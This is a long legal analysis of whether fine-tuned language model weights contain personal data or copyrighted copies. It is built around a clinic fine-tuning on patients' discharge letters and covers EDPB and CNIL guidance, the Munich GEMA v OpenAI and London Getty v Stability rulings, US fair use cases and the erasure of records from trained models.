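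In experiments, fine-tuned models have reproduced training data. The commissioner answers that a match can be a coincidence, and that the court counts only means of identification that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort. Extracting the data takes expertise, and confirming that an output is real requires the training data for comparison. Breaking through a developer's safeguards may also be a crime in Germany.

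Three conclusions follow for the clinic:

- Storing a model on its server is not processing, so data protection law doesn't apply to the file.
- Patients can demand access, correction or deletion for what goes into the system and what comes out of it, but not for the model itself.
- If another company broke the law when it trained the model, the clinic may still use it.

The commissioner said fine-tuning still needs a legal basis and should use as little personal data as possible. Organisations that run a model should also add their own filters against extraction. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view of models in October 2023, comparing them to statistical reports, which draw on personal data without containing any.

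### Problems with the argument

The argument about tokens would also imply that a discharge letter stored on a computer isn't personal data. The computer stores the letter as character codes, and the code for "M" contains no information about a patient either. The letter is personal data because the file keeps the characters in order. A model doesn't keep the order of most of its training text, and to that extent the commissioner is right. But if it gives a probability of nearly 100% to each successive token of a patient's name, number and diagnosis, it has kept those in order. The Swiss law firm VISCHER makes a similar comparison in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). The numbers in a scanned CV mean nothing to a reader until an image viewer turns them into a picture, but the scan still contains personal data.

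The lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, object to HmbBfDI's reading of the law. Under 2007 guidance from European regulators, information can relate to a person through its content, the purpose of using it, or the result of using it, and any one of these is enough. HmbBfDI considered only content. People use chatbots to ask about individuals, and the answers can affect those individuals. Moerel and Storm also reject the Danish comparison, because a statistical report can't answer questions about a named person.

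The commissioner's reply on extraction is weakest in a case like the clinic's. Researchers need the training data to count how often extraction succeeds, but a cousin can find a family history plausible without it. In the experiment with American family doctors' notes, the details on an appointment reminder were enough to make the model copy from the notes, without the researchers defeating any safeguards. A partner hospital that questioned its own lawful copy of the model would not seem to be breaking any safeguard either.

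Other German regulators were not persuaded. Moerel and Storm quote a September 2024 statement by the joint conference of the German authorities, which includes Hamburg, that processing of personal data cannot be ruled out in the vast majority of cases.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

That same month, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board answered on December 17, 2024, in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. National regulators should take "utmost account" of the opinion in their investigations, although a court could disagree with it.

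Paragraph 29 covers models that can never be anonymous because they are meant to provide information about people in the training data. The board's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and any model designed to answer questions about a particular person using personal data from its training. The clinic's model would fall into this category if the clinic wanted it to fill in a returning patient's history from its training data. A model meant only to turn the doctor's notes in the prompt into a letter would not, and the clinic could try to show that it is anonymous.

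In paragraph 31, the board contradicts Hamburg's position. It considers that information from training may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, represented by mathematical objects that differ from the original data but can still carry its information. If someone can obtain information from the model about an identifiable person in the training data by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

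Under paragraph 43, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that only succeed some of the time
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

The standard applies to every person in the training data, so a low average leak rate doesn't satisfy it. If the model protects almost all of the clinic's patients but easily reveals the one with a rare disease, the model is not anonymous.

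Paragraph 41 lists what regulators may consider when they decide which means are reasonably likely. The table applies each factor to the clinic.

| Factor | The clinic's model |
|---|---|
| The training data, the model and the training method | Letters that name patients and repeat their details, in a set small enough for the weights to hold a lot about each one |
| The setting in which the clinic uses or releases the model | Staff only, outsiders who send queries, or a partner that holds the file |
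| Other information that would help to identify someone | The partner's own records of shared patients; names and appointment dates known to relatives and billing staff |
| The cost and time needed to get that information | Nothing, for people who already have it |
| Available technology and its likely development | Published extraction methods, which keep improving |

The clinic also has to consider people who shouldn't have access, such as a thief or a former employee. Under paragraph 44, an assessment of the model should consider direct access to it, which an output filter doesn't protect against.

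The clinic has to prove its claim. Regulators will look for test results, a description of who ran the tests and how, and an analysis comparing the amount of training data with the number of weights. The board warns that passing a test against a known attack is evidence only that the model resists that attack. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the clinic's measures worked, it may conclude that the clinic has breached its duty of accountability.

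The board includes membership inference among the tests, but HmbBfDI set it aside because it reveals nothing about what a model stores. The board's choice is better for health records, because just learning that a letter was in the training data can reveal a diagnosis.

### Keeping the model, answering queries and handing over the weights

France's regulator, the CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a model may have memorized personal data, including names or exact dates of birth in the training data, rare cases, near-duplicates, many parameters relative to the amount of data, fine-tuning on personal data, and the lack of a guarantee such as differential privacy. If the clinic fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on its unedited letters in the ordinary way, all of these would probably apply,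 and the clinic would have to attack its own model to find out what personal data can be extracted.

The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports, with the patients' names replaced by codes, to help write new ones. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop testing there if it assumes that the patient data are just as easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to measure the risk to patients separately. Stopping early takes less work, but the hospital then has to protect the model as if anyone could extract the reports from it.

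**Kept in-house.** The board accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use. The CNIL says restricting access can reduce the risk but doesn't automatically make it insignificant. Receptionists and billing staff have the appointment details that worked so well in the American experiment, so the clinic should expect its model to count as personal data. The clinic is already the controller of the letters, so this changes less than it might seem. It has to protect the weights as it protects the records, decide which staff may query the model, tell patients about the training and set a date for deleting the model. If the clinic destroys old letters when their retention period ends but keeps weights trained on them, it is still keeping some of those patients' data.

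Suppose the partner's doctors send queries to a model on the clinic's server. The CNIL accepts that a system built around a model that is not anonymous can make extracting personal data so unlikely that using the system falls outside the GDPR. Users must be unable to reach or copy the model itself, and the provider must always test the complete system with attacks. Access limits, changes to the model's outputs, encryption and logging can all help prevent extraction. The clinic remains responsible for the model behind the system.

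An output filter is harder to build for a letter-writing tool than for a general chatbot, since the tool has to print patients' names. The clinic could block any name, date or number that wasn't in the doctor's prompt. That would catch most identifiers from other patients' letters, but it wouldn't stop the model from adding a diagnosis it memorized in training about the patient the doctor named.

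If the clinic hands over the weights, those system-level protections no longer bind the partner, which also has its own records of patients whom both hospitals have treated. Unless the clinic can show that the model is anonymous under those conditions, giving the partner the weights is a disclosure of personal data. The clinic can't say which patients' data are in the model, so it should treat the handover as sharing information about every patient whose letters it used.

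The clinic then needs a legal basis and one of the GDPR's special grounds for health data. The ground for managing health care might cover a drafting tool for its own doctors, but it is harder to apply to one for another hospital's doctors. If the partner is outside the European Economic Area, the rules on international transfers apply too. A contract in which the partner promises not to extract anything is worth having, and the board counts legal safeguards as part of the setting. But the CNIL treats such promises as an addition to technical anonymisation, not a substitute for it.

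Publishing the weights would be much harder to justify, because the clinic would be disclosing health data to an unlimited number of strangers and could not withdraw it. To share a model safely, the clinic would have to start before training by removing identifiers and near-duplicates and applying differential privacy to each patient's letters as a group, then test the model against someone who holds the weights and knows the patients.

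### What the partner has to check

The opinion also covers the later consequences if a developer trained a model without a legal basis. Under the Hamburg view, there would be none for the partner. The board distinguishes three scenarios and reaches that result only for a model that has become anonymous.

In the first case, the clinic trained the model unlawfully, the model retains personal data, and the clinic itself uses the model. A regulator that orders the clinic to delete the data also prevents the clinic from using them in the model. If the clinic relies on its legitimate interests to justify using the model, the regulator should count the unlawful training against the clinic.

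In the second scenario, the partner uses a model that retains the patients' data. The partner is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing, and regulators should ask whether it made an appropriate check that the clinic had trained the model lawfully. The board leaves the depth of that check to depend on the risk to the people in the training data, which for discharge letters is high. A careful partner would ask the clinic:

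1. Where did the training data come from, and did any of them originate in a data breach?
2. Has a regulator or court found that the training was unlawful?
3. What legal basis did the clinic have for the training, and what did it tell patients?
4. Does the clinic claim that the model is anonymous, and which tests support the claim?
5. Will the clinic tell the partner if it later has to correct or delete a patient's data?

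The first two come directly from the board. The others follow from the partner's duty to show that its own use is lawful. The partner needs its own legal basis and should consider whether technical limits prevent it from getting at the patients' data. Such limits weigh in its favour if it can't bypass them, but someone who holds the weights can bypass most technical limits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to sign a declaration that includes compliance with data protection law. A regulator may take that declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive.

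In the third scenario, the clinic trained the model unlawfully but made it anonymous before anyone used it. The GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach doesn't make the partner's use unlawful, although a regulator can still penalise the clinic for the training. The partner needs more than a statement that the model is anonymous. Once its doctors paste letters into the model, the GDPR applies to those letters.

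A partner that skips these checks could lose the model. Regulators can order a controller to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, though they must consider whether a less drastic measure, such as retraining, would be enough. National law can go further. The board mentions that the Italian data protection code prohibits using data processed in breach of the rules.

### Personal data for whom

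An article by David Rosenthal, which VISCHER published within days of the Hamburg paper, takes a position between Hamburg's and the board's. Rosenthal argues that the same model can contain personal data for one user and none for another, depending on whether someone with access is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that brings the data out and whether the people who see the answer can tell whom it concerns. He compares the model to a vault full of personal data and the prompt to its key. For people without a key, the vault contains no personal data, though they may have a duty to keep out anyone who has one.

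Rosenthal uses Donald Trump's date of birth, which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave correctly, as an example of information that is in a model. For the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the same model gave October 9, 14 and 3, 1987 as Rosenthal increased the randomness of its word choice. He concluded that the model contained the month and year but not the day. When he asked about "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave October 11 with fairly high probability, so that date probably was in the model, and it could be personal data even if it is wrong.

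On this view, a company that uses a general model to summarise its own documents has no duties towards the celebrities in the model's training data, because its staff have no reason to ask about them. But a company that runs a public chatbot has to expect such questions. This seems sensible, because it would be odd if a clinic that downloaded an open-weight model to tidy up its letters became responsible for every politician's biography in the weights.

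The view is less convincing when it relies on people's lack of interest, because the board considers means that the controller "or another person" might use. That includes outsiders who were never supposed to have access, and some of them will be interested. VISCHER also set aside training on confidential data, as in the clinic's model, and accepts that this can be a problem if someone extracts the data.

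The Court of Justice moved towards the relative view in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about coded data rather than AI. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because coding can effectively prevent the recipient from identifying anyone (CJEU, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, reads the case the same way.

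The ruling weakens the strictest view, that weights are personal data for everybody as long as anyone could identify a patient from them. It doesn't help the clinic, though, because a model trained on unedited letters can output the name next to the diagnosis, and the partner then needs no further information to identify the patient. Deloitte, by contrast, received comments with codes in place of names. The relative view could make a difference if the clinic removed names and other identifying details before training and gave the weights to a company that had no patients in common with it and no other way to link the text to anyone.

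Even then, the clinic would probably have to name the partner in its privacy notice, as it must name an AI company that receives pasted letters, because the court judged that duty from the sender's position. VISCHER adds that an organisation that can't identify anyone itself still discloses personal data if it passes the information to someone who can.

### The objection that nobody could comply

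If weights are personal data, patients can ask the holder for access to what the weights contain about them, and in some cases for correction or deletion. The holder can't look up a patient in billions of numbers, and retraining a large model for every request would be prohibitively expensive. On this argument, treating weights as personal data would make large language models nearly illegal in Europe. VISCHER quotes the Swiss lawyer David Vasella, who suspects that fear of such a ban inspired the Hamburg paper.

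Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, sought public comment on these problems in the summer of 2025. In its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, it counted paraphrases as memorization, since they can also identify a person. It also asked whether every calculation inside a model processes the memorized data, even when the answer contains nothing personal. If so, the clinic's model processes all the patient data it has memorized each time it drafts a letter.

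Two of the authority's staff presented the results in January 2026 (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026, *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*). They had analysed 30 responses, more than half of them from business. One sixth of the responses held that language models are never anonymous, and one sixth that they always are, which the presenters noted contradicts the EDPB. The other two thirds wanted a decision based on the risk in each case. On extraction, 37% considered the risk real or high and 27% low. For patients' rights, 76% favoured measures around the model, such as filters on its outputs, and only 4% thought unlearning was usable.

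In its response, *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), Germany's digital industry association Bitkom argued that storing data means keeping them so that someone can retrieve them in their original format, while a model only encodes statistical relationships. That definition would exclude much ordinary storage, such as a compressed photograph that has lost some detail. The digital-policy association D64 (2025) took the opposite position in its response, arguing that because providers can't verifiably show that nobody is identifiable, regulators must treat their models as processing personal data, with all the legal consequences.

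One reply to the objection is that what a rule covers doesn't depend on how hard it is to obey. Moerel and Storm make this point about security. The GDPR requires measures to prevent leaks because the data are personal, so the success of those measures can't make the data non-personal. They add that the main providers already handle requests about their chatbots by blocking incorrect answers.

The duties are also more flexible than the objection assumes. Regulators must choose proportionate measures, and the board says they may consider technical and financial feasibility, the volume of data and the risk to people. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue for a graded approach, in which memorization itself needs a legal justification but the harm becomes more serious as the information becomes easier to reach. A filter may be enough for an incorrect birthday in a public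 chatbot, but it is a poor response for a psychiatric diagnosis in weights that another hospital holds, because that hospital can switch the filter off.

The objection is also much weaker for the clinic than for the developer of a general model, because the clinic has its own training file and knows whose letters are in it. It can remove one patient's letters and repeat the fine-tuning, which for an adapter costs a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a large model from scratch. If it can't afford to do that when a patient asks, it has a reason not to train on identifiable letters. Reaching the copies at the partner hospital is harder, and the GDPR requires the clinic to tell recipients about a deletion unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

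### Where the law stood in late 2026

The German federal regulator's consultation drew a range of opinions and was explicitly not a decision. The DSK, the joint conference of German data protection authorities, has asked lawmakers to consider rules for operating models that have memorized personal data. Its request also covers reusing data collected for other purposes, including health data, to develop an organisation's own specialised models. Fine-tuning on discharge letters is an example of such reuse. The request suggests that the authorities don't think the existing legal bases fit these uses well.

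The CNIL has gone furthest in telling organisations what to do. It recommends that providers regularly recheck models they found to be anonymous, since better extraction methods may change that conclusion. If someone extracts personal data from such a model, the provider may have to report a data breach. The provider isn't necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the new method, but the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model. The CNIL has promised separate guidance on the obligations of those who supply non-anonymous models to others.

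In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to add a paragraph to the definition to take account of *EDPS v SRB*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) calls the result an "entity-relative" test, under which whether information is personal data depends on who holds it. GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor firmly opposed the new definition in a joint opinion.

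The member states removed the proposed change to the definition of personal data. A draft of February 20, 2026 already left it out, and the position they agreed on October 21 keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A Council of the EU working paper instead proposes a new Article 29a, which would move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone from the GDPR's introductory recitals into a binding article. It would also instruct the EDPB to issue an opinion on when coding or anonymising data effectively prevents others from identifying anyone. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text.

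Until they do, the old definition, the court's ruling and the EDPB's opinion apply. The Commission's version would have helped most where the holder of the weights has no realistic way of identifying anyone. It would have done little for a partner hospital with a model that outputs its patients' names.

California settled part of the question by statute. AB 1008, signed in September 2024, amended the state's consumer privacy law from January 1, 2025. Under the amended law, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. A month before the signing, Bloomberg Law reported on the Hamburg paper under the title *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). Since the EDPB's opinion, the two sides have been closer than that title suggests, because both consider what personal information someone can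 get out of a model.

The Californian wording refers to capability and doesn't expressly limit this to means that people are reasonably likely to use, so a model that reveals a name only after thousands of attempts might still qualify. But it refers to AI systems, not weights, so a company with a strong output filter could argue that its system isn't capable of revealing anyone. The amendment doesn't specify how a business should delete a person's information from a model.

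AB 1008 will rarely apply to the clinic, because the law it amended exempts most patient records. It matters more to a gym or a retailer that fine-tunes a model on customers' messages. HIPAA has no equivalent clause about AI systems, but it protects identifiable health information in any form or medium. That seems to cover weights that produce a patient's diagnosis when someone types the patient's name, so a US clinic would be wise to sign the same kind of agreement before sharing the weights as it would before sharing the letters.

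## Whether courts treat a model as holding copies

Regulators have mostly discussed in general terms whether weights can hold someone's data, while judges in copyright cases have considered particular models and works. Copyright gives authors control over copying, so a songwriter who objects to a company keeping or distributing a model may have to show that the model contains the song. The judge then has to decide, as a question of fact, whether the weights hold it. This matters to record holders because the same training process puts song lyrics and discharge letters into weights.

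The courts' answers on copyright don't carry over directly to data protection. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts, so a judge looks for a copy. A data protection regulator looks for an identifiable person, because privacy law protects facts about people however they are worded. The table applies both kinds of law to things the clinic's fine-tuned model might write.

| What the model writes | Copyright | Data protection |
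|---|---|---|
| The clinic's standard advice on wound care, word for word | A copy, if the advice is original enough for protection | Not personal data |
| A named patient's diagnosis, in new words | Not a copy, because a diagnosis is a fact | Personal data |
| A whole letter about a named patient | A copy, if the letter is original enough; the rights belong to the doctor or the clinic | Personal data |
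| The wrong diagnosis for a named patient | Not a copy | Can still be personal data |

A ruling that a model holds a copy is therefore more useful to the clinic than a ruling that it doesn't, because weights that can hold a verse of a song can also hold a paragraph of a letter. A model may still reveal who has HIV even if a judge finds that it holds no copy.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Rolf Zuckowski's "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". GEMA had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and had received much of the actual text.

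The Munich regional court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on November 11, 2025. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court found unauthorised copying both inside the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in the chatbot's answers.

The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' answers to decide what the models contained. The two were almost identical, and the judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The law firm Peterka Partners summarised the evidence of memorization as near-identical answers to simple prompts.

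EU law covers copying "by any means and in any form", and a copy counts even if people need a machine to perceive it. The judges held that the lyrics were reproducibly fixed in the parameters, and that it made no difference that the parameters were only probability values. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The Hamburg data protection commissioner's argument about personal data is similar. OpenAI also argued that the users who type the prompts are responsible for the answers. The judges rejected this second argument because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models.

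Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that all the evidence concerned what ChatGPT could be induced to output, and that the court assumed what this revealed about the parameters. That describes the evidence fairly, but the court's inference seems sound. If someone types only a song's title and the chatbot produces the verse without looking it up, the words must have come from the weights. The objection is stronger as a point of law, because one can accept that the weights contain enough information to produce a text and still doubt that this makes them a copy of it.

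### Why the data mining exception didn't help OpenAI

EU law lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns and other information), unless the rights holder has opted out. OpenAI relied on this exception. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court split the process into three phases: assembling the training material, training the model, and using it afterwards.

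The exception covers copies that the analysis needs, such as those a developer makes when converting files to another format. The court accepted that learning statistical patterns counts as such analysis. But memorization goes further because, according to Conventus Law, the works end up in the model's parameters. The exception is based on the assumption that analysis doesn't affect the author's sales and licences, which is false if the model can reproduce the work.

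Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* reads the ruling as confirming that developers can rely on the exception as long as training doesn't lead to memorization. This fits the court's reasoning better than the view of some commentators that the exception never covers AI training. Under Open Future's reading, a developer's legal position depends on whether the finished model has memorized its training data, which can be measured and which the developer can influence. For example, MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* points to training methods that leave random tokens out of the loss calculation, similar to the safeguard in the Apertus models.

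Similarly, under privacy law, the clinic might have a good legal basis for training on its letters but none for passing on a model that reproduces them.

The ruling is not final. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the same court decided GEMA's case against the AI music company Suno. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", and Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) describes whether the AI stores the songs as a central question. Suno denied copying them directly but admitted that it had used "Forever Young" during development. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), the court ruled largely for GEMA and barred Suno from copying certain songs or training on them without permission. The Suno judgment isn't final either.

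### Getty's photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Getty Images, a picture agency, had accused the developer, Stability AI, of training the model on millions of its pictures.

Getty dropped its main claims during the trial. It could not show that the training had taken place in Britain, and Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy" that someone else made. Under the British statute, an article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have broken the law. Getty argued that the weights met this test, whether or not they still contained any photographs, because anyone training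 the model in Britain would have had to copy Getty's photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" doesn't have to be a physical object, so a file of weights on a server can qualify. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and in paragraph 600 she found that by the end of training the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". She described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training.

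Getty didn't argue that the weights contained its photographs, and the expert evidence supported the judge's conclusion. The weights of early versions of the model were a 3.44-gigabyte file, while a collection of training images takes up about 220 terabytes. The collection is some 64,000 times larger, so the weights could not hold all of it.

That comparison can't show whether the model holds a particular picture. A language model with room for only a few bits per document can still recite most of *Harry Potter*. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues chose 350,000 of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, and recovered about a hundred near-copies of the originals. So the model did hold some images, but Getty had not shown that any of its own were among them.

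Getty's trade mark claim, which had very limited success, hinted at the same effect. Some early versions of the model generated pictures with the watermark of Getty or its iStock brand. The watermark appears on vast numbers of preview images online, so the model had processed it far more often than any single photograph.

Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal can't settle everything, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. Most obviously, it leaves out the claims about training and outputs that Getty gave up at trial.

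### Whether Munich and London disagree

The law firm Osler contrasts the two rulings in *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* and expects an international consensus to take years. But on whether a model holds copies, which is what matters to a record holder, the rulings differ mostly in the evidence.

The Munich judges inferred that OpenAI's model had memorized the lyrics because ChatGPT's answers matched them. If ChatGPT had never repeated the lyrics and GEMA had shown only that OpenAI trained on them, the judges would have had no basis for finding a copy in the model. The London judge rejected Getty's claim because Stable Diffusion didn't store the works. If Getty had entered a photograph's caption, received an almost identical photograph, and argued that the picture was in the weights, she would have needed a different reason to reject the claim.

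The British and German statutes don't require different answers. British law treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying it. Under German law, something is a copy if it fixes the work in a form that can make it perceptible to people, directly or indirectly. A model that prints a verse on request seems to meet both tests.

Some disagreement about the law may remain. The Munich court never had to consider Getty's argument that a model can be an infringing copy because of how the developer made it, even if it contains no copies. The London judge described weights as learned patterns, which might lead another British judge to call a memorized verse just a very detailed pattern. That would be odd, because the result would depend on what the contents are called rather than on whether anyone can extract them.

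The London ruling does not show that weights never hold records. Its finding concerned one image model and one agency's photographs, and nobody in the case disputed it. A clinic's own extraction tests would be much better evidence of whether its model holds records.

### Text retrieved into a context

The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI, and its adviser wants it to decide the part about retrieval. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. In July 2023 one of the publisher's websites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton, and a user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that Gemini's answer described a pool 25 metres long, which the article never mentioned. The company relies on a special right that EU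 law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his view on November 3, 2026. He considers the questions about training inadmissible, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles and because training isn't an online use of them. He addressed the questions anyway, and his general position is that the data mining exception permits training on protected works (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

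The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses the trained model under its own heading, separately from the copies a developer makes before and during training. This discussion is in the part he calls hypothetical, where he warns that some of his views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases, so it is weak authority on whether weights are a copy. Verfassungsblog (2025) predicted that the court could probably avoid this "tricky question", and his advice would let it do so.

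Szpunar's reasoning on retrieval is firmer. When a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question, its software may make technical copies. He thinks some of these copies matter legally and others don't, depending on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. He rejects the idea that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to this use, but he doesn't think the dolphin summary infringes their rights.

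The opinion does not bind the court, whose judges began deliberating that day and had not ruled by early December 2026.

If the judges follow him, and if courts apply the same approach outside the press, the copy in a model's context would often have no copyright consequences. For example, the clinic's assistant might fetch a page from a drug handbook the clinic subscribes to and tell the doctor the maximum dose. The clinic has lawful access to the page, and the dose is a fact. That reasoning doesn't help the clinic when the assistant fetches a patient's letter, because the clinic has to protect the facts in it.

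Copyright law also makes allowances for brief copies. EU law exempts some temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process with a lawful purpose. In the United States, a copy must last for more than a "transitory duration" to count, and in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that television data kept in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds did not qualify. It would be harder to argue that a 24-hour prompt cache is transitory. The GDPR has no such allowance, so a provider that holds a letter in memory for three seconds has still processed it.

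### American law on weights

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. The definition does not exclude a model's weights, but American judges have disagreed about whether they are copies.

In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, dismissed the novelist Richard Kadrey's claim that Meta's Llama models were themselves adaptations of the books used to train them, calling the theory nonsensical. In August 2024 another San Francisco judge, William Orrick, let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contained their pictures, even though the pictures might exist in the model only as mathematical representations. The London judge later found that the same family of models stored none of Getty's images, but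 Orrick had to assume at that stage that the artists' allegations were true.

The 2025 rulings mostly concerned fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some unauthorised copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the author's market. A court that finds fair use has decided that any copying was excusable, not that the weights hold no copy.

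In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, even though he assumed that each trained model kept compressed copies of them, as the authors suing the company contended. He noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and the authors did not allege that any had reached users. He refused to excuse the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

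Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria also found fair use, ruling for Meta in a case that had evidence about memorization. Even prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data had produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The book extraction study likewise recovered almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* from a Llama model, but it recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from the same model.

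A developer can also lose a copyright case without any finding about the weights. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected its fair use defence. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the infringement ruling in September 2026. The copying Ross did to train its tool was enough for infringement. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in those cases soon.

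The US Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training that a model's weights can infringe copyright if the model has retained or memorized a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. In that case, people who copy the weights may be copying the work too, even if they had no part in the training. Courts can use the report as guidance but don't have to follow it.

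The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the book extraction studies, and the law professor James Grimmelmann make the fullest argument for this position in *The Files are in the Computer*. They say a model has memorized a particular piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. They argue that a model that has memorized a work in this sense is a copy of it under the statute's definition, and that the copying happens during training, so an output that repeats the text only shows that the model already contained a copy.

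The main argument against treating a model as holding copies is that it is a machine for producing text, and no copy exists until someone prompts it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a machine such as a video recorder copies whatever its owner puts into it, whereas a model can produce a work that the user never supplied. Their reply seems right when a short prompt produces a long passage. It is less clear when the user has to supply most of the text or try many times, because much of the result then comes from the user or from chance.

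Their definition is also easier to meet than the EDPB's test for personal data. It requires only that someone could reconstruct the work from the weights, while the board considers the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A passage that would take trillions of tries to extract might therefore count as a copy in the weights under their definition without making the model personal data under the board's test.

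The Copyright Office's point about people who copy weights matters most when the clinic gives its model to the partner hospital. If the clinic fine-tuned all the weights of an open model, the file it sends also contains whatever the model memorized in its original training. With Llama 3.1 70B as the base, the file would contain most of a *Harry Potter* book as well as parts of the patients' letters. Under the Munich court's reasoning, and the Copyright Office's, the clinic would be copying both. If it sent only an adapter, the file would not contain the book, but it would still contain anything the adapter had memorized from the letters.

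## Whether a record can be taken out of a trained model

Suppose a patient with five letters among the clinic's 10,000 asks the clinic to delete her data. By then the letters have been used to fine-tune a model, and the partner hospital has a copy of its weights.

The clinic may have to refuse part of the request. National laws usually require it to keep medical records for years, and the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for such duties. But training a drafting tool is a separate use of the letters, so the patient may be entitled to have them removed from the model while the originals stay in the record system. HIPAA gives patients a right to copies and corrections but no general right to deletion.

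### Deleting the file and filtering the answers

The clinic can delete the five letters from its training file in a few minutes. That keeps them out of future training runs but leaves the existing weights unchanged.

The clinic can also filter the model's output to withhold any answer that contains her name or record number. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the clinic then has to keep a list of the people who asked it to forget them. Storing scrambled versions of the names helps a little, but anyone with a full list of the clinic's patients could scramble those names the same way and look for matches.

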